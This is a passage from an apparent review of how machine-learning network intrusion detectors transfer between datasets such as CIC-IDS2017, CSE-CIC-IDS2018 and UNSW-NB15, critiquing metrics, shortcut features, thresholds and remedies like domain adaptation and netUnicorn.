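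The two datasets' labels also have to match. This is simplest when a model only separates attacks from benign traffic, but the test dataset may still contain attack types that the training dataset lacks. For example, port scans make up 29% of the attack flows in CIC-IDS2017. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has no port-scan class, though its infiltration attacks include some scanning. A model trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data therefore encounters both a new network and a kind of attack largely missing from its training data.

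Many models also need features on a common scale. Min-max scaling, for example, replaces a value x with (x − min)/(max − min). Suppose packet counts in the source run from 0 to 10,000, and a model learns to flag flows with a scaled value above 0.05, or 500 packets. If counts in the target run only from 0 to 1,000 and researchers rescale them by their own range, the same rule flags flows above 50 packets. Rescaling this way could improve or worsen detection, but it uses the range of the whole target dataset, attacks included, which a defender installing the detector would not know. Researchers should therefore calculate the scaling from the source alone, as Hakim and colleagues did.

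The alarm threshold needs similar care. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) tested four models on CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a corrected version of each, which they call LycoS. XGBoost, trained on the corrected 2018 data and tested on the corrected 2017 data, had an AUROC of 0.81 but an F1 of only 0.36. Judging by these scores, it flagged about a fifth of the attack flows. A lower threshold would have caught more, but choosing one with the test dataset's labels would measure how well the detector works after local tuning. Setting the threshold on benign traffic from the test dataset is a reasonable compromise, because a defender could collect such traffic from their own network.

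F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the target. A detector that flags every flow has a detection rate of 100% and a precision equal to the share of attacks, π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

A classifier that labels every flow as an attack has an F1 score of 0.18 if 10% of the flows are attacks and 0.88 if 78% are. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore better than this baseline in the first case but worse in the second.

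Hakim and colleagues tested a decision tree on two samples of WUSTL. It detected 97.6% of attacks in both, but its F1 was 0.53 on the first and 0.13 on the second. They call the first sample balanced, but its published scores imply that about 37% of its flows were attacks. The second sample kept the dataset's natural mix, with 7.3% attacks. The tree also flagged about 99% of benign flows in both samples, so flagging every flow would have given a slightly higher F1 on each.

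The same tree scored 0.17 on Gotham's "balanced" sample and 0.18 on its natural one. Hakim and colleagues conclude that the choice of sample can reverse which network appears harder. The F1 scores do reverse, but the "balanced" Gotham sample seems to have contained only about 10% attacks, nearly the same share as the natural one. The reversal therefore reflects the different mixtures of traffic more than any difference between the networks.

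### Separate training on two datasets

Some papers use the term "cross-dataset generalisation" for a different experiment. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, describe a system that detects attacks and uses a language model to write advice on stopping them. Its accuracy was 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15. Under the heading "Cross-Dataset Generalization", they take the small difference as evidence that the system generalises strongly.

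However, Islam and Saha trained a separate neural network on each dataset, with different numbers of layers, and tested each one only on other records from the same dataset. This shows that one general design can be fitted to two datasets, but it is little evidence of how either trained detector would perform on a new computer network. By the same standard, the time-to-live rule would count as generalising perfectly if researchers could choose a new cut-off for every laboratory.

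The labels would have made even a real transfer test hard to interpret. Reconnaissance, exploits and fuzzers in UNSW-NB15 were counted as DDoS attacks so that both datasets would have the same three classes. A model that had correctly learned to recognise floods would then be marked wrong for not classifying a port scan as DDoS.

### Results from one dataset to another

Layeghy and Portmann ran one of the broader comparisons in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022). They trained seven models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three, using the standard set of 43 features. One of the datasets was Bot-IoT, another UNSW dataset, which contains attacks on smart devices. Campos's *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* also includes transfers between CIC-IDS2017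 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

The table gives F1 scores for models built from decision trees. The last column gives the score of a detector that flags every flow in the target. The results from Al-Riyami and colleagues were obtained after relabelling, and those from Hakim and colleagues use the natural mix of traffic.

| Study | Source → target | Model | F1 within source | F1 on target | F1 if everything is flagged |
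|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Riyami and colleagues | NSL-KDD → gureKDD | Random forest | About 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| | gureKDD → NSL-KDD | Random forest | About 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Layeghy and Portmann | UNSW-NB15 → Bot-IoT | Extra Tree | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | Bot-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | Extra Tree | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cantone and colleagues | CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
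| | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Campos | CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | – | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 → ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| | ToN-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset → Gotham | Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
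| | Edge-IIoTset → WUSTL | Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The transfer from NSL-KDD to gureKDD is by far the best result. Its accuracy and F1 imply a detection rate of at least 99% and a false-positive rate of at most 1.3%. But the two datasets are closely related, and denial-of-service floods dominate the score. When Al-Riyami and colleagues used a random forest to classify attacks by family, its F1 was 0.98 for denial of service, 0.62 for probing, 0.05 for privilege escalation and below 0.01 for break-ins from outside.

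The random forest's results between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT are worse than its F1 scores suggest, with accuracy below 50% in both directions. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, it flagged 38% of the attacks and 62% of the benign flows. When trained on ToN-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15, it flagged 53% of the attacks and 84% of the benign flows.

The logistic regression model that Hossain and colleagues trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged more than 99% of both the attack and the benign records in ToN-IoT. Its F1 was still high, at 0.875, because about 78% of the records were attacks.

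Failures this complete can have simple causes. Hossain and colleagues converted protocols and services into numbers before training. If they assigned the numbers separately for each dataset, the same number could stand for different protocols, which would resemble the naming problem in NSL-KDD and gureKDD.

Hakim and colleagues' models did somewhat better on Gotham than on WUSTL. Their best model on Gotham, a small recurrent neural network, flagged 61% of attacks and about 34% of benign flows, so it could still partly distinguish the two. On WUSTL, the same model flagged 67% of attacks and about 99% of benign flows. Hakim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues, which excluded addresses and ports and found that F1, averaged over classes, fell by up to 30 percentage points when models were trained on one industrial dataset and tested on another.

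Cantone and colleagues avoid the problem of flagging everything by using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the true labels. With TP for detected attacks, FN for missed ones, FP for false alarms and TN for benign flows correctly left alone, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0 and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Averaged over their models and datasets, the coefficient fell from 0.95 within a dataset to 0.29 across datasets. (The second figure treats one negative score as positive. With the sign corrected, it is 0.27.)

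The scores behind this average varied widely. When trained on the corrected 2018 data and tested on the corrected 2017 data, a decision tree scored 0.01, while linear discriminant analysis, the simplest of the four models, scored 0.60. When the datasets were swapped, the same linear model scored −0.15. It had usually been the weakest model when trained and tested on the same dataset, so those scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for a new network.

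Research teams can also get very different results from training and testing on the same two datasets. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had an F1 of 0.26 in Cantone and colleagues' experiments and 0.78 in Campos's. Campos had removed most of the benign flows from the 2018 data, so attacks made up 58% of his test set, compared with 17% of theirs. With 17% attacks, his model's F1 would have been about 0.62, so the difference in attack share accounts for a little under a third of the gap. He had also trained on fewer benign flows, which tends to make a model raise more alarms.

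### Which attacks transfer

An overall score averages over different attacks, and detection of some may transfer much better than detection of others. According to Cantone and colleagues, D'hooge and colleagues tested only denial-of-service and botnet attacks on the 2017 and 2018 datasets in a 2020 study, and concluded that the models could not work properly on an unseen network. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues covered more attacks in *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection* (2023), with more mixed results. They trained 12 types of model on each class of attack in CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table shows the best F1 for each class, with two scores where the 2018 data were divided into two test sets.

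| Attack | Best F1 on 2017 data | Best F1 on 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over SSH and FTP | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DDoS | 0.999 | 0.968, 0.999 |
| Botnet | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Denial of service | 0.998 | 0.849, 0.998 |
| Web attacks | 0.988 | 0.434, 0.381 |
| Infiltration | 0.912 | 0.175, 0.432 |

These results show that some of what a model learns transfers, at least between two datasets from the same institute. They also fit the expectation that floods and repeated password guesses leave clearer traces in flow records than attacks on web pages do. When one model covered all the attacks, the best F1 was 0.72, with a detection rate of 81% and a precision of 64%.

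However, these are the best results from many combinations of models and settings, and the combinations that scored highest on the 2018 data often did not score highest on the 2017 data. For botnets, the best F1 was 0.984 but the next best was 0.827. A defender would have to choose a model before seeing labelled attacks on the new network, and could easily choose a worse one.

It is also unclear what the successful models had learned. The best model for password guessing had access to every feature, including the destination port, which alone could have been enough to identify SSH and FTP logins. The evidence that models learned attack patterns is stronger for DDoS attacks. A logistic regression model still reached 0.999 on one of the test sets after the researchers removed the ten most informative features, including the timestamp, the destination port and the initial window size.

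Cantone and colleagues also trained separate models for individual attacks, but tested them in both directions and on the corrected datasets. For seven attacks, including Hulk, Slowloris, SSH and FTP password guessing, and botnets, 40 of the 112 combinations of model and datasets had a coefficient above 0.5, which they counted as partial transfer. No combination did for Slowhttptest, infiltration or the three web attacks. They reported the best of three runs each time, so typical results may be lower.

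Some of the datasets had too few examples of web attacks and infiltration for the models to learn them well, even when training and testing used the same network. The models' failure to detect these attacks on another dataset is therefore weak evidence about the attacks themselves. The Slowhttptest results are more informative, because the models recognised this attack well when trained and tested on the same dataset but never when tested on the other one.

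### When transfer works in only one direction

Cantone and colleagues trained models on FTP password guessing from CIC-IDS2017, and these models recognised the same attack very well in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Models trained on the 2018 version of the attack did well on other flows from the 2018 dataset, but had a coefficient below 0.01 on the 2017 data.

The 2018 attack has 193,354 flows, but Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues counted only 53 after removing duplicates, in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*. A model trained on such a narrow version of an attack probably won't recognise more varied versions, though a model trained on varied examples may recognise the narrow one.

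The pattern is reversed for floods made with the tool LOIC. Models trained on the corrected 2018 data recognised the 2017 floods almost perfectly, but models trained on the corrected 2017 data scored close to zero on the 2018 floods. Neither dataset is therefore better training data for every attack.

Layeghy and Portmann found an even larger asymmetry. Their Extra Tree model, a decision tree with randomly chosen cut-offs, scored 0.95 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on Bot-IoT, but 0.05 when the datasets were swapped. Cantone and colleagues describe a similar result from Sarhan and colleagues, whose models averaged 0.88 and 0.09 on the same pair.

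Most of this difference may come from the share of attacks in each dataset. Attacks make up 99.6% of Bot-IoT and 4% of UNSW-NB15, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 1.00 on the first and 0.08 on the second. The 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of about 90%, but Bot-IoT has so few benign flows that F1 barely reflects false alarms. Layeghy and Portmann also found that the model relied mainly on the highest time-to-live value in each flow, so even this result may depend on an artefact that the two datasets share.

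The same caution applies to their other results. After training on Bot-IoT, three of their four supervised models got identical scores to one another on every target dataset, which suggests they had learned the same crude rule. Across all datasets, only 14 of the 48 supervised transfer results beat flagging all traffic as an attack.

F1 scores may not be comparable between studies of the same datasets. According to Cantone and colleagues, Popoola and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.79 for a model trained on ToN-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15. Layeghy and Portmann's four supervised models all scored below 0.01 on the same transfer. The studies used different models, but they may also have calculated F1 differently. On a dataset that is 96% benign, a score that also counts correctly classified benign flows can be high even if the detector misses every attack.

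### Anomaly detectors on a second network

Anomaly detectors need the benign traffic in the two datasets to be similar, but the attacks can differ. Verkerken and colleagues explicitly required benign traffic in both datasets to come from the same distribution. They chose CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because the same software simulated users in both, although the first network had only 14 machines and the second had about 500.

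They trained four models on 50,000 benign flows each: an autoencoder, a one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and a method based on principal component analysis, which summarises the features with a few weighted sums. All four did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by an average of 26% on the other dataset. Cantone and colleagues give the average loss in AUROC as 30%, with the smallest loss, 18%, for the support vector machine. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain this loss in AUROC.

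Results are worse when the benign traffic is less closely related. Cantone and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study in which Sičić and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors on four datasets. The average AUROC fell from 0.97 within a dataset to 0.61 across datasets for autoencoders, and from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, for principal components analysis.

Layeghy and Portmann conclude that anomaly detectors generalise better than supervised ones, because the anomaly detectors' F1 fell by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 56 for the supervised detectors. But the anomaly detectors started with lower scores, which left less room for a fall. They were also tested on different data, with equal numbers of attack and benign flows. Flagging every flow as an attack would give an F1 of 0.67 on such data, and only 7 of the 36 transfer results were higher, one of them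 by less than 0.001. The smaller fall is therefore poor evidence that anomaly detectors would be more useful on a new network.

### How much of the loss comes from the new network

Studies usually measure how much a detector's performance drops on another dataset by comparing its score there with its score on a random split of the original dataset. If near-copies of test records in the training data have inflated the random-split score, some of the apparent drop would appear even on new data from the original network.

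Campos provides a better comparison because he also tested models on whole campaigns left out of training. The next table shows how well models detected attacks in each dataset after training on that dataset's other campaigns, and after training on the other dataset. The false-positive rates are calculated from his detection rates and balanced accuracies.

| Target and model | Training data | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
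|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random forest | Other campaigns | 0.767 | 68.6% | 14.2% |
| | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.776 | 68.3% | 10.9% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost | Other campaigns | 0.580 | 42.9% | 6.9% |
| | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.381 | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017, random forest | Other campaigns | 0.519 | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.459 | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost | Other campaigns | 0.596 | 47.4% | 2.8% |
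| | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.274 | 29.5% | 20.9% |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest trained on a different network detected almost the same share of attacks as one trained on other campaigns from 2018, with slightly fewer false alarms. Campos writes that performance drops sharply between datasets, but this result shows no such drop from his stricter baseline, the model trained on other 2018 campaigns.

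On CIC-IDS2017, the random forest's F1 was 0.997 with a random split, 0.519 with campaigns held out and 0.459 after transfer. Nearly nine-tenths of the total drop therefore occurred within the same network. After transfer, F1 fell by only a further 0.060, but the false-positive rate almost quadrupled, which would matter a great deal to an analyst.

XGBoost's F1 fell much more on the same target, from 0.596 to 0.274, and it flagged a fifth of benign flows as attacks. Cantone and colleagues got 0.998 with XGBoost on a random split of this dataset. If that score is a fair baseline, a little over half of the total fall came from the stricter split and the rest from the change of dataset.

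After transfer, XGBoost had a lower F1 than the random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, partly because it flagged fewer flows as attacks. It caught fewer attacks but raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. The random forest had the higher F1 because 58% of the test flows were attacks. If only 1% were, about 65% of XGBoost's alarms would be real, compared with 6% of the random forest's, and XGBoost would have the higher F1, at about 0.35 compared with 0.11.

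The two kinds of training data differ in their attacks as well as their network. CIC-IDS2017 has only one botnet campaign and one DDoS campaign, so holding out either left the model with no example of that attack, whereas a model trained on the 2018 data had many. The wider range of attacks may therefore have raised the transfer scores while the change of network lowered them, and the two effects could partly cancel out. He also reported hold-out scores for several tree depths, and the table uses the best score for each model, which slightly favours the hold-out results.

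No other study in the main table includes a campaign hold-out for comparison. Hossain and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, Cantone and colleagues used a random 80/20 split, and Hakim and colleagues divided Edge-IIoTset so that each part had the same share of attacks. If related flows ended up in both the training and test sets, the reported losses overstate how much performance drops because of a new network. This would not change the low scores on the target dataset, and a detector that flags more benign flows than attacks there has not transferred, even if it scored well on the dataset it was trained on.

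## Why detectors fail on a second network, and attempts to fix it

A detector that does badly on a second dataset may have learned a shortcut, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the result. Benign traffic differs, the alarm threshold may no longer fit, and different software may have produced the flow records. The second dataset's makers may also have labelled flows by different rules or used the same name for a different attack. Most transfer tests change all of these at once. To find out which one matters, researchers have to change one at a time.

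| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Remove or alter the suspect feature and repeat the transfer |
| Different benign traffic | Keep the attack flows and replace only the benign ones |
| Misplaced threshold | Check how well the scores rank flows, then set a new threshold |
| Different flow software | Run both programs on the same packets |
| Different labels | Relabel the target by the source's rules and rescore the same predictions |
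| Different attack, same name | Run the new version of the attack on the old network |

### Removing suspect features

Hakim and colleagues note that researchers most often blame failure on a second network on fields that identify where a flow came from. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, checked this by removing features in stages from an XGBoost model trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The same program had produced the flow records for both datasets, and they used equal numbers of attack and benign flows from each, so neither a difference in software nor a difference in the proportion of attacks could explain a poor score.

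| Features removed | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Attacks missed on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% |
| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% |
| The same, plus the server's TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% |

The score on UNSW-NB15 hardly changed, so it could not be used to identify the harmful features. Atif and Ali conclude that the problem is spread across many features, but the main shortcut may simply have been the three features removed in the last step, when F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.81. Two of them measure window size, which depends partly on the operating system. Removing only these three features would test this explanation.

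The 0.81 is optimistic because Atif and Ali chose this feature set by its score on the 2018 data. The detector also flagged 27% of the benign flows in that data. A model trained on the 2018 data with the same features detected only 4% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. Its balanced accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

Layeghy and Portmann looked for shortcuts with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. They trained an Extra Tree model on Bot-IoT and tested it on ToN-IoT. Every feature except the highest time-to-live value contributed zero, so the model classified traffic with a single comparison. It reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for flagging all traffic as attacks. When they swapped the datasets, F1 was 0.24 and no single feature separated the two classes.

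The same research group made both datasets, so the better result probably comes from a shared artefact. SHAP can't confirm this, because it shows which feature a model used but not why that feature worked. Changing the time-to-live values in ToN-IoT and rerunning the model would give a clearer answer.

### Misplaced thresholds

A detector can rank flows well on a new network and still have its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose attacks there score between 0.2 and 0.4 and benign flows score below 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every attack, while a threshold of 0.15 would catch them all without a false alarm. If both kinds of flow score anywhere between 0 and 0.4, no threshold will separate them.

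*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a random forest trained on benign traffic and DDoS floods from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested on two capture days from CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of DDoS attacks from the same institute. The forest classified almost all the traffic as benign. The author then recalibrated it using the labels of the earliest 1–10% of each day's flows. Recalibration leaves the trees unchanged and fits a curve that converts the forest's scores into probabilities, which mainly moves the threshold for classifying a flow as an attack.

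| Measure | First capture | Second capture |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality (about 0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Matthews coefficient before recalibration | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Best Matthews coefficient afterwards | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Average error in the model's confidence, before and after | 0.93, 0.11 | 0.91, 0.02 |

Recalibration largely fixed the forest on the second day, when it already ranked flows well, but left it weak on the first day, when its ranking was poor. Its confidence became far more accurate on both days, so an operator who monitored only the accuracy of its confidence would have thought recalibration had worked both times.

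The fix also needed labelled attacks from the new network. Even 1% of the second capture is about 11,700 flows, and about 97% of this dataset's flows are attacks. A defender would have such labels only after the flood had begun and someone had identified it. Resetting the threshold using only benign traffic would be more realistic, but the study did not test this.

### What feature drift can explain

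The same study attributes the failed transfer to drift, meaning that the features' values had changed. It measures drift with the population stability index. For each feature, this divides the source values into ten equally large groups and compares the share of flows in each:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of source flows in group i and qᵢ is the share of target flows. By convention, 0.25 or more counts as severe drift. Of the 45 features that the two datasets share, 36 reached that level.

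However, a change in the mix of traffic can produce severe drift on its own. The benign share fell from about 38% in the source to 3% in the target. Imagine a feature that is low in every benign flow and high in every attack flow, in both datasets. With just those two groups, its index is

(0.38 − 0.03) ln(0.38 / 0.03) + (0.62 − 0.97) ln(0.62 / 0.97) ≈ 1.05.

That is four times the threshold for severe drift, although neither benign traffic nor attacks have changed. A detector using this feature would work perfectly on both datasets.

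The study's other measure of drift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between a feature's two cumulative distributions. The change in the mix of benign and attack traffic could raise it to 0.35 at most, but the most affected features reached 0.76–0.79. Their values must therefore have changed within the benign traffic, the attack traffic or both.

The attacks labelled "DDoS" changed between 2018 and 2019. The 2018 floods came from the tools HOIC and LOIC, while many of the 2019 attacks are reflection attacks, in which forged requests make other servers send their replies to the victim. The author acknowledges that the experiment does not separate drift from this change in the attacks.

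### Flow software, labels and attack names

Two programs can turn the same packets into different flow records. One may record a nine-second connection as 9, in seconds, and the other as 9,000, in milliseconds. They may also give the same feature different names. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* found only 24 shared features when it matched the columns of the two datasets by exact name, but 45 when it allowed for different spellings. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026), which compares feature sets on botnet attacks against smart devices, also warns that how features are extracted can introduce bias.

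But differences in software can't be the main explanation for most of the failures above. Layeghy and Portmann used datasets that a single program had converted, as did Atif and Ali, and the detectors in both studies still failed in most transfers.

Labels are easier to check because doing so doesn't require retraining. For example, researchers could score the same predictions against the original and corrected labels of CIC-IDS2017 to see how many of a detector's false alarms were really port scans.

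Researchers need control of a network to isolate the effect of a different attack. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, had that control on a university campus, where they ran password-guessing attacks against a web service. Four models trained on attacks made with the tool Patator had F1 scores of 0.88–0.97 on campus data. When the team attacked with another tool, Hydra, the scores were 0.81–0.87, mainly because the models missed more attacks. After the team added Hydra attacks to the training data, the scores rose to 0.91–0.96. Some of the drop in scores that researchers might attribute to a new network can therefore come from a new attack tool.

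Atif and Ali's models may have failed on UNSW-NB15 because its attacks differ more from those in the training data, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Most attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 generate a lot of traffic, so models trained on them may learn to flag high volume. The exploits and backdoors in UNSW-NB15 generate much less. If this explanation is right, the models should still catch the denial-of-service attacks in UNSW-NB15, but Atif and Ali did not record results by attack type.

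### Moving attacks between networks

In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) introduce XeNIDS, a framework that takes benign traffic from a single network for both training and testing and varies only the attacks, which can come from any network. They reason that normal traffic is specific to each network, while an attack behaves in much the same way everywhere.

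Each type of attack had its own random forest, which used 12 features per flow. The forests for ToN-IoT reached an F1 of 82.1% on botnets from other networks, although none had trained on botnet traffic. The forests for Bot-IoT, also trained without botnet traffic, reached 47.8%.

The 82.1% is weaker evidence for zero-day detection than it seems. For each unknown attack, Apruzzese and colleagues tested all of a network's forests on labelled samples of that attack and kept the best one, but a defender would not have those samples.

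Some of the botnet traffic may also have been familiar. UNSW-NB15 has no botnet class, so the team must have counted two of its nine attack classes as botnets. Both UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT have a backdoor class. If the team counted backdoors as botnets, a forest trained on ToN-IoT had already trained on that type of attack under another name.

A third problem is that all the botnet flows came from other networks and all the benign flows came from the home network, so a forest could score well by flagging any flow that seemed to come from another network. Adding benign flows from the botnets' networks to the test would reveal this, because the forest would flag them too. XeNIDS always uses benign traffic from the home network, so its tests cannot detect the problem.

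There is good evidence that the origin of traffic affects detection once the training data includes attacks from other networks. Apruzzese and colleagues trained forests on benign traffic from a home network and attacks from elsewhere, then tested them on more examples of the same attacks. The average F1 was at least 98.6% for every home network and attack family. For the two UNSW-NB15 botnet classes, F1 was 83.4% against benign traffic from their own network and 99.9% against benign traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacks were the same, so they were easier to detect only because the benign traffic came from a different network.

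Apruzzese and colleagues noticed a similar jump when they moved the botnet from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into UNSW-NB15. They argued that an artefact was unlikely because the botnet was also easy to detect in its original dataset. That argument doesn't apply to the two UNSW-NB15 classes, which were harder to detect in their original dataset. However, the benign traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 may happen to contain nothing like them.

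The team was more cautious about datasets whose makers had used different flow software. They compared the forests that detected Rbot, a botnet from the CTU-13 dataset, on four home networks. Total bytes were important in all the forests, but the importance of most other features, including duration, varied. If the forests had all learned how Rbot behaves, they should have relied on more of the same features. The team could not rule out that some had learned traces of the network or the software.

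### When two datasets have too much in common

Successful transfer needs as much scrutiny as failure. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 share many attack tools, as well as the software that simulated users and produced the flow records. A detector that had learned to recognise the password-guessing tool Patator could do well on both datasets and then miss the same kind of attack carried out with Hydra.

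*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* offers a partial check because it also tested whether models could identify the type of attack. The random forest trained on the 2017 data had a balanced accuracy of 79% on the 2018 data when separating attacks from benign traffic, but 16% when identifying the attack type.

In the other direction, the forest's balanced accuracy was 20%. It classified 80% of flows correctly, but about 80% of the flows were benign, so calling every flow benign would have done equally well. Both datasets contain the same main types of attack, so a model that had learned what distinguishes each type should have done better.

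However, the forest trained on the 2018 data failed on CIC-DDoS2019, even though both datasets come from the same institute and the same flow software. To find out how much shared attack tools and flow software help, researchers could repeat one of the successful attacks on the 2018 network with a different tool, then process the packets with different flow software.

### Common feature sets

The simplest remedy is to describe all traffic with the same features. Sarhan and colleagues found that four popular datasets had only three features in common, so they converted the original packets from all four to their standard set of 43. An Extra Tree model did better with these than with each dataset's original features, but it was trained and tested on the same dataset each time.

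Layeghy and Portmann's supervised models used this set and still did badly in most transfers. A shared feature set makes a fair transfer test possible, but this one includes suspected shortcuts such as time-to-live and window size.

### Training on several datasets

Training on several networks should make a model less likely to learn rules that depend on one network's peculiarities, because such rules will make mistakes on the others. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite recent analyses in which dataset diversity was a main factor in how well models transferred.

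In XeNIDS, forests trained only on the botnets of CTU-13 had an F1 of 38.1% on denial-of-service attacks from other datasets. When Apruzzese and colleagues trained additional forests on those attacks, F1 rose to 99.9%. But the test used other flows from the same attacks, so the detector had already seen these attacks in training, and the new forests could have detected them by recognising that the traffic came from a different dataset.

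Merging datasets can create a new shortcut. Sarhan and colleagues combined their four converted datasets into one. Nearly all the flows in Bot-IoT are attacks, while nearly all those in UNSW-NB15 are benign. A model trained on both could score very well by identifying which dataset each flow came from, just as the pneumonia detector used each hospital's pneumonia rate. A better test would be to train on three of the datasets and use the fourth only for the final score.

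### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation changes the model instead of the data. In one common form, the detector is a neural network that trains on labelled flows from the old network and unlabelled flows from the new one. A second model learns to identify which network each flow came from, using the detector's internal representation of the flow. The detector is trained to make this difficult, so that it relies on features that look the same on both networks. This is meant to reduce the divergence term in the earlier formula for target error, but it does not ensure that any single rule works well on both networks.

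In the invented lab example, time-to-live values differ between the two networks, so adaptation would help by pushing the detector to ignore them. But it could also remove a useful feature. In the lab, where half of the flows were attacks, 49% of all flows had three or more failed logins. On a real network with hardly any attacks, only about 4% would. Failed logins would then reveal which network a flow came from, so adaptation would push the detector to ignore them too, even though they are the only feature that reflects the attack.

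A network that supplies unlabelled traffic for training is no longer unseen. To support a claim about zero-day attacks, researchers would also have to keep the test attack out of that traffic. Beltiukov and colleagues mention domain adaptation as one of several methods that improve the model but take its training data as given, and they did not include it in their comparisons. The recalibration on CIC-DDoS2019 needed labels from the target, which provide more information than unlabelled traffic, but the detector was still weak on one of the two days.

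### Explaining a model and collecting new data

Beltiukov and colleagues changed the training data instead. They built netUnicorn, a platform that lets researchers describe an experiment in a short program and run it on many machines in different networks. Using the platform, they repeatedly trained a model, extracted a readable decision tree with Trustee, looked for a shortcut, and changed the experiment so that the shortcut would no longer work.

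They trained four models to detect password guessing on the campus network. The test network consisted of machines at three cloud providers, and none of its traffic was used for training in this experiment.

| Round | Change to the training data | F1 on campus | F1 on the clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | One connection per guess, more benign traffic of more kinds | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

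In the first round, all four models relied almost entirely on time-to-live. Nearly all the benign machines on campus had the same time-to-live, so the models treated other values as signs of an attack and raised many false alarms on the clouds. In the second round, the models relied on the server's initial window size. In the third, the tree used packet and segment sizes, which could plausibly distinguish repeated login attempts from ordinary use.

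Scores fell on campus while they rose on the clouds. Anyone choosing among the three datasets by the usual test would have picked the worst one.

The team also tried methods that took less work. Collecting more data with the original design gave scores of 0.51–0.57 on the clouds, so quantity alone did not help. Deleting the time-to-live feature gave 0.55–0.87, depending on the model. Deleting window size from the second dataset raised the two neural networks to about 0.9 but left the two tree-based models at 0.58 and 0.63. Removing a shortcut can therefore be enough for one model but barely help another, perhaps because the second model learns a different shortcut.

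This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but the clouds were not a completely unseen target. The team looked at the cloud scores after each round and called window size a shortcut partly because those scores were poor. A third network, used only once at the end, would have been a better test. The team also wrote the scripts for both networks and tested only one type of attack. The third round changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most.

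Beltiukov and colleagues also trained the models on data from two networks, the campus and a hybrid in which campus machines contacted a server in the cloud. Scores on the clouds rose by 0.01–0.04, to 0.95–0.97. This supports training on several networks, though the hybrid resembled the clouds more than the campus did.

### Pretrained traffic models and language models

Pretrained traffic models, such as ET-BERT and NetMamba, first train on unlabelled traffic. Some learn to fill in hidden parts of the traffic, and others learn to recognise two altered copies of the same sequence of flows as related. Researchers hope this teaches the models how traffic works in general, so that they depend less on the labelled dataset.

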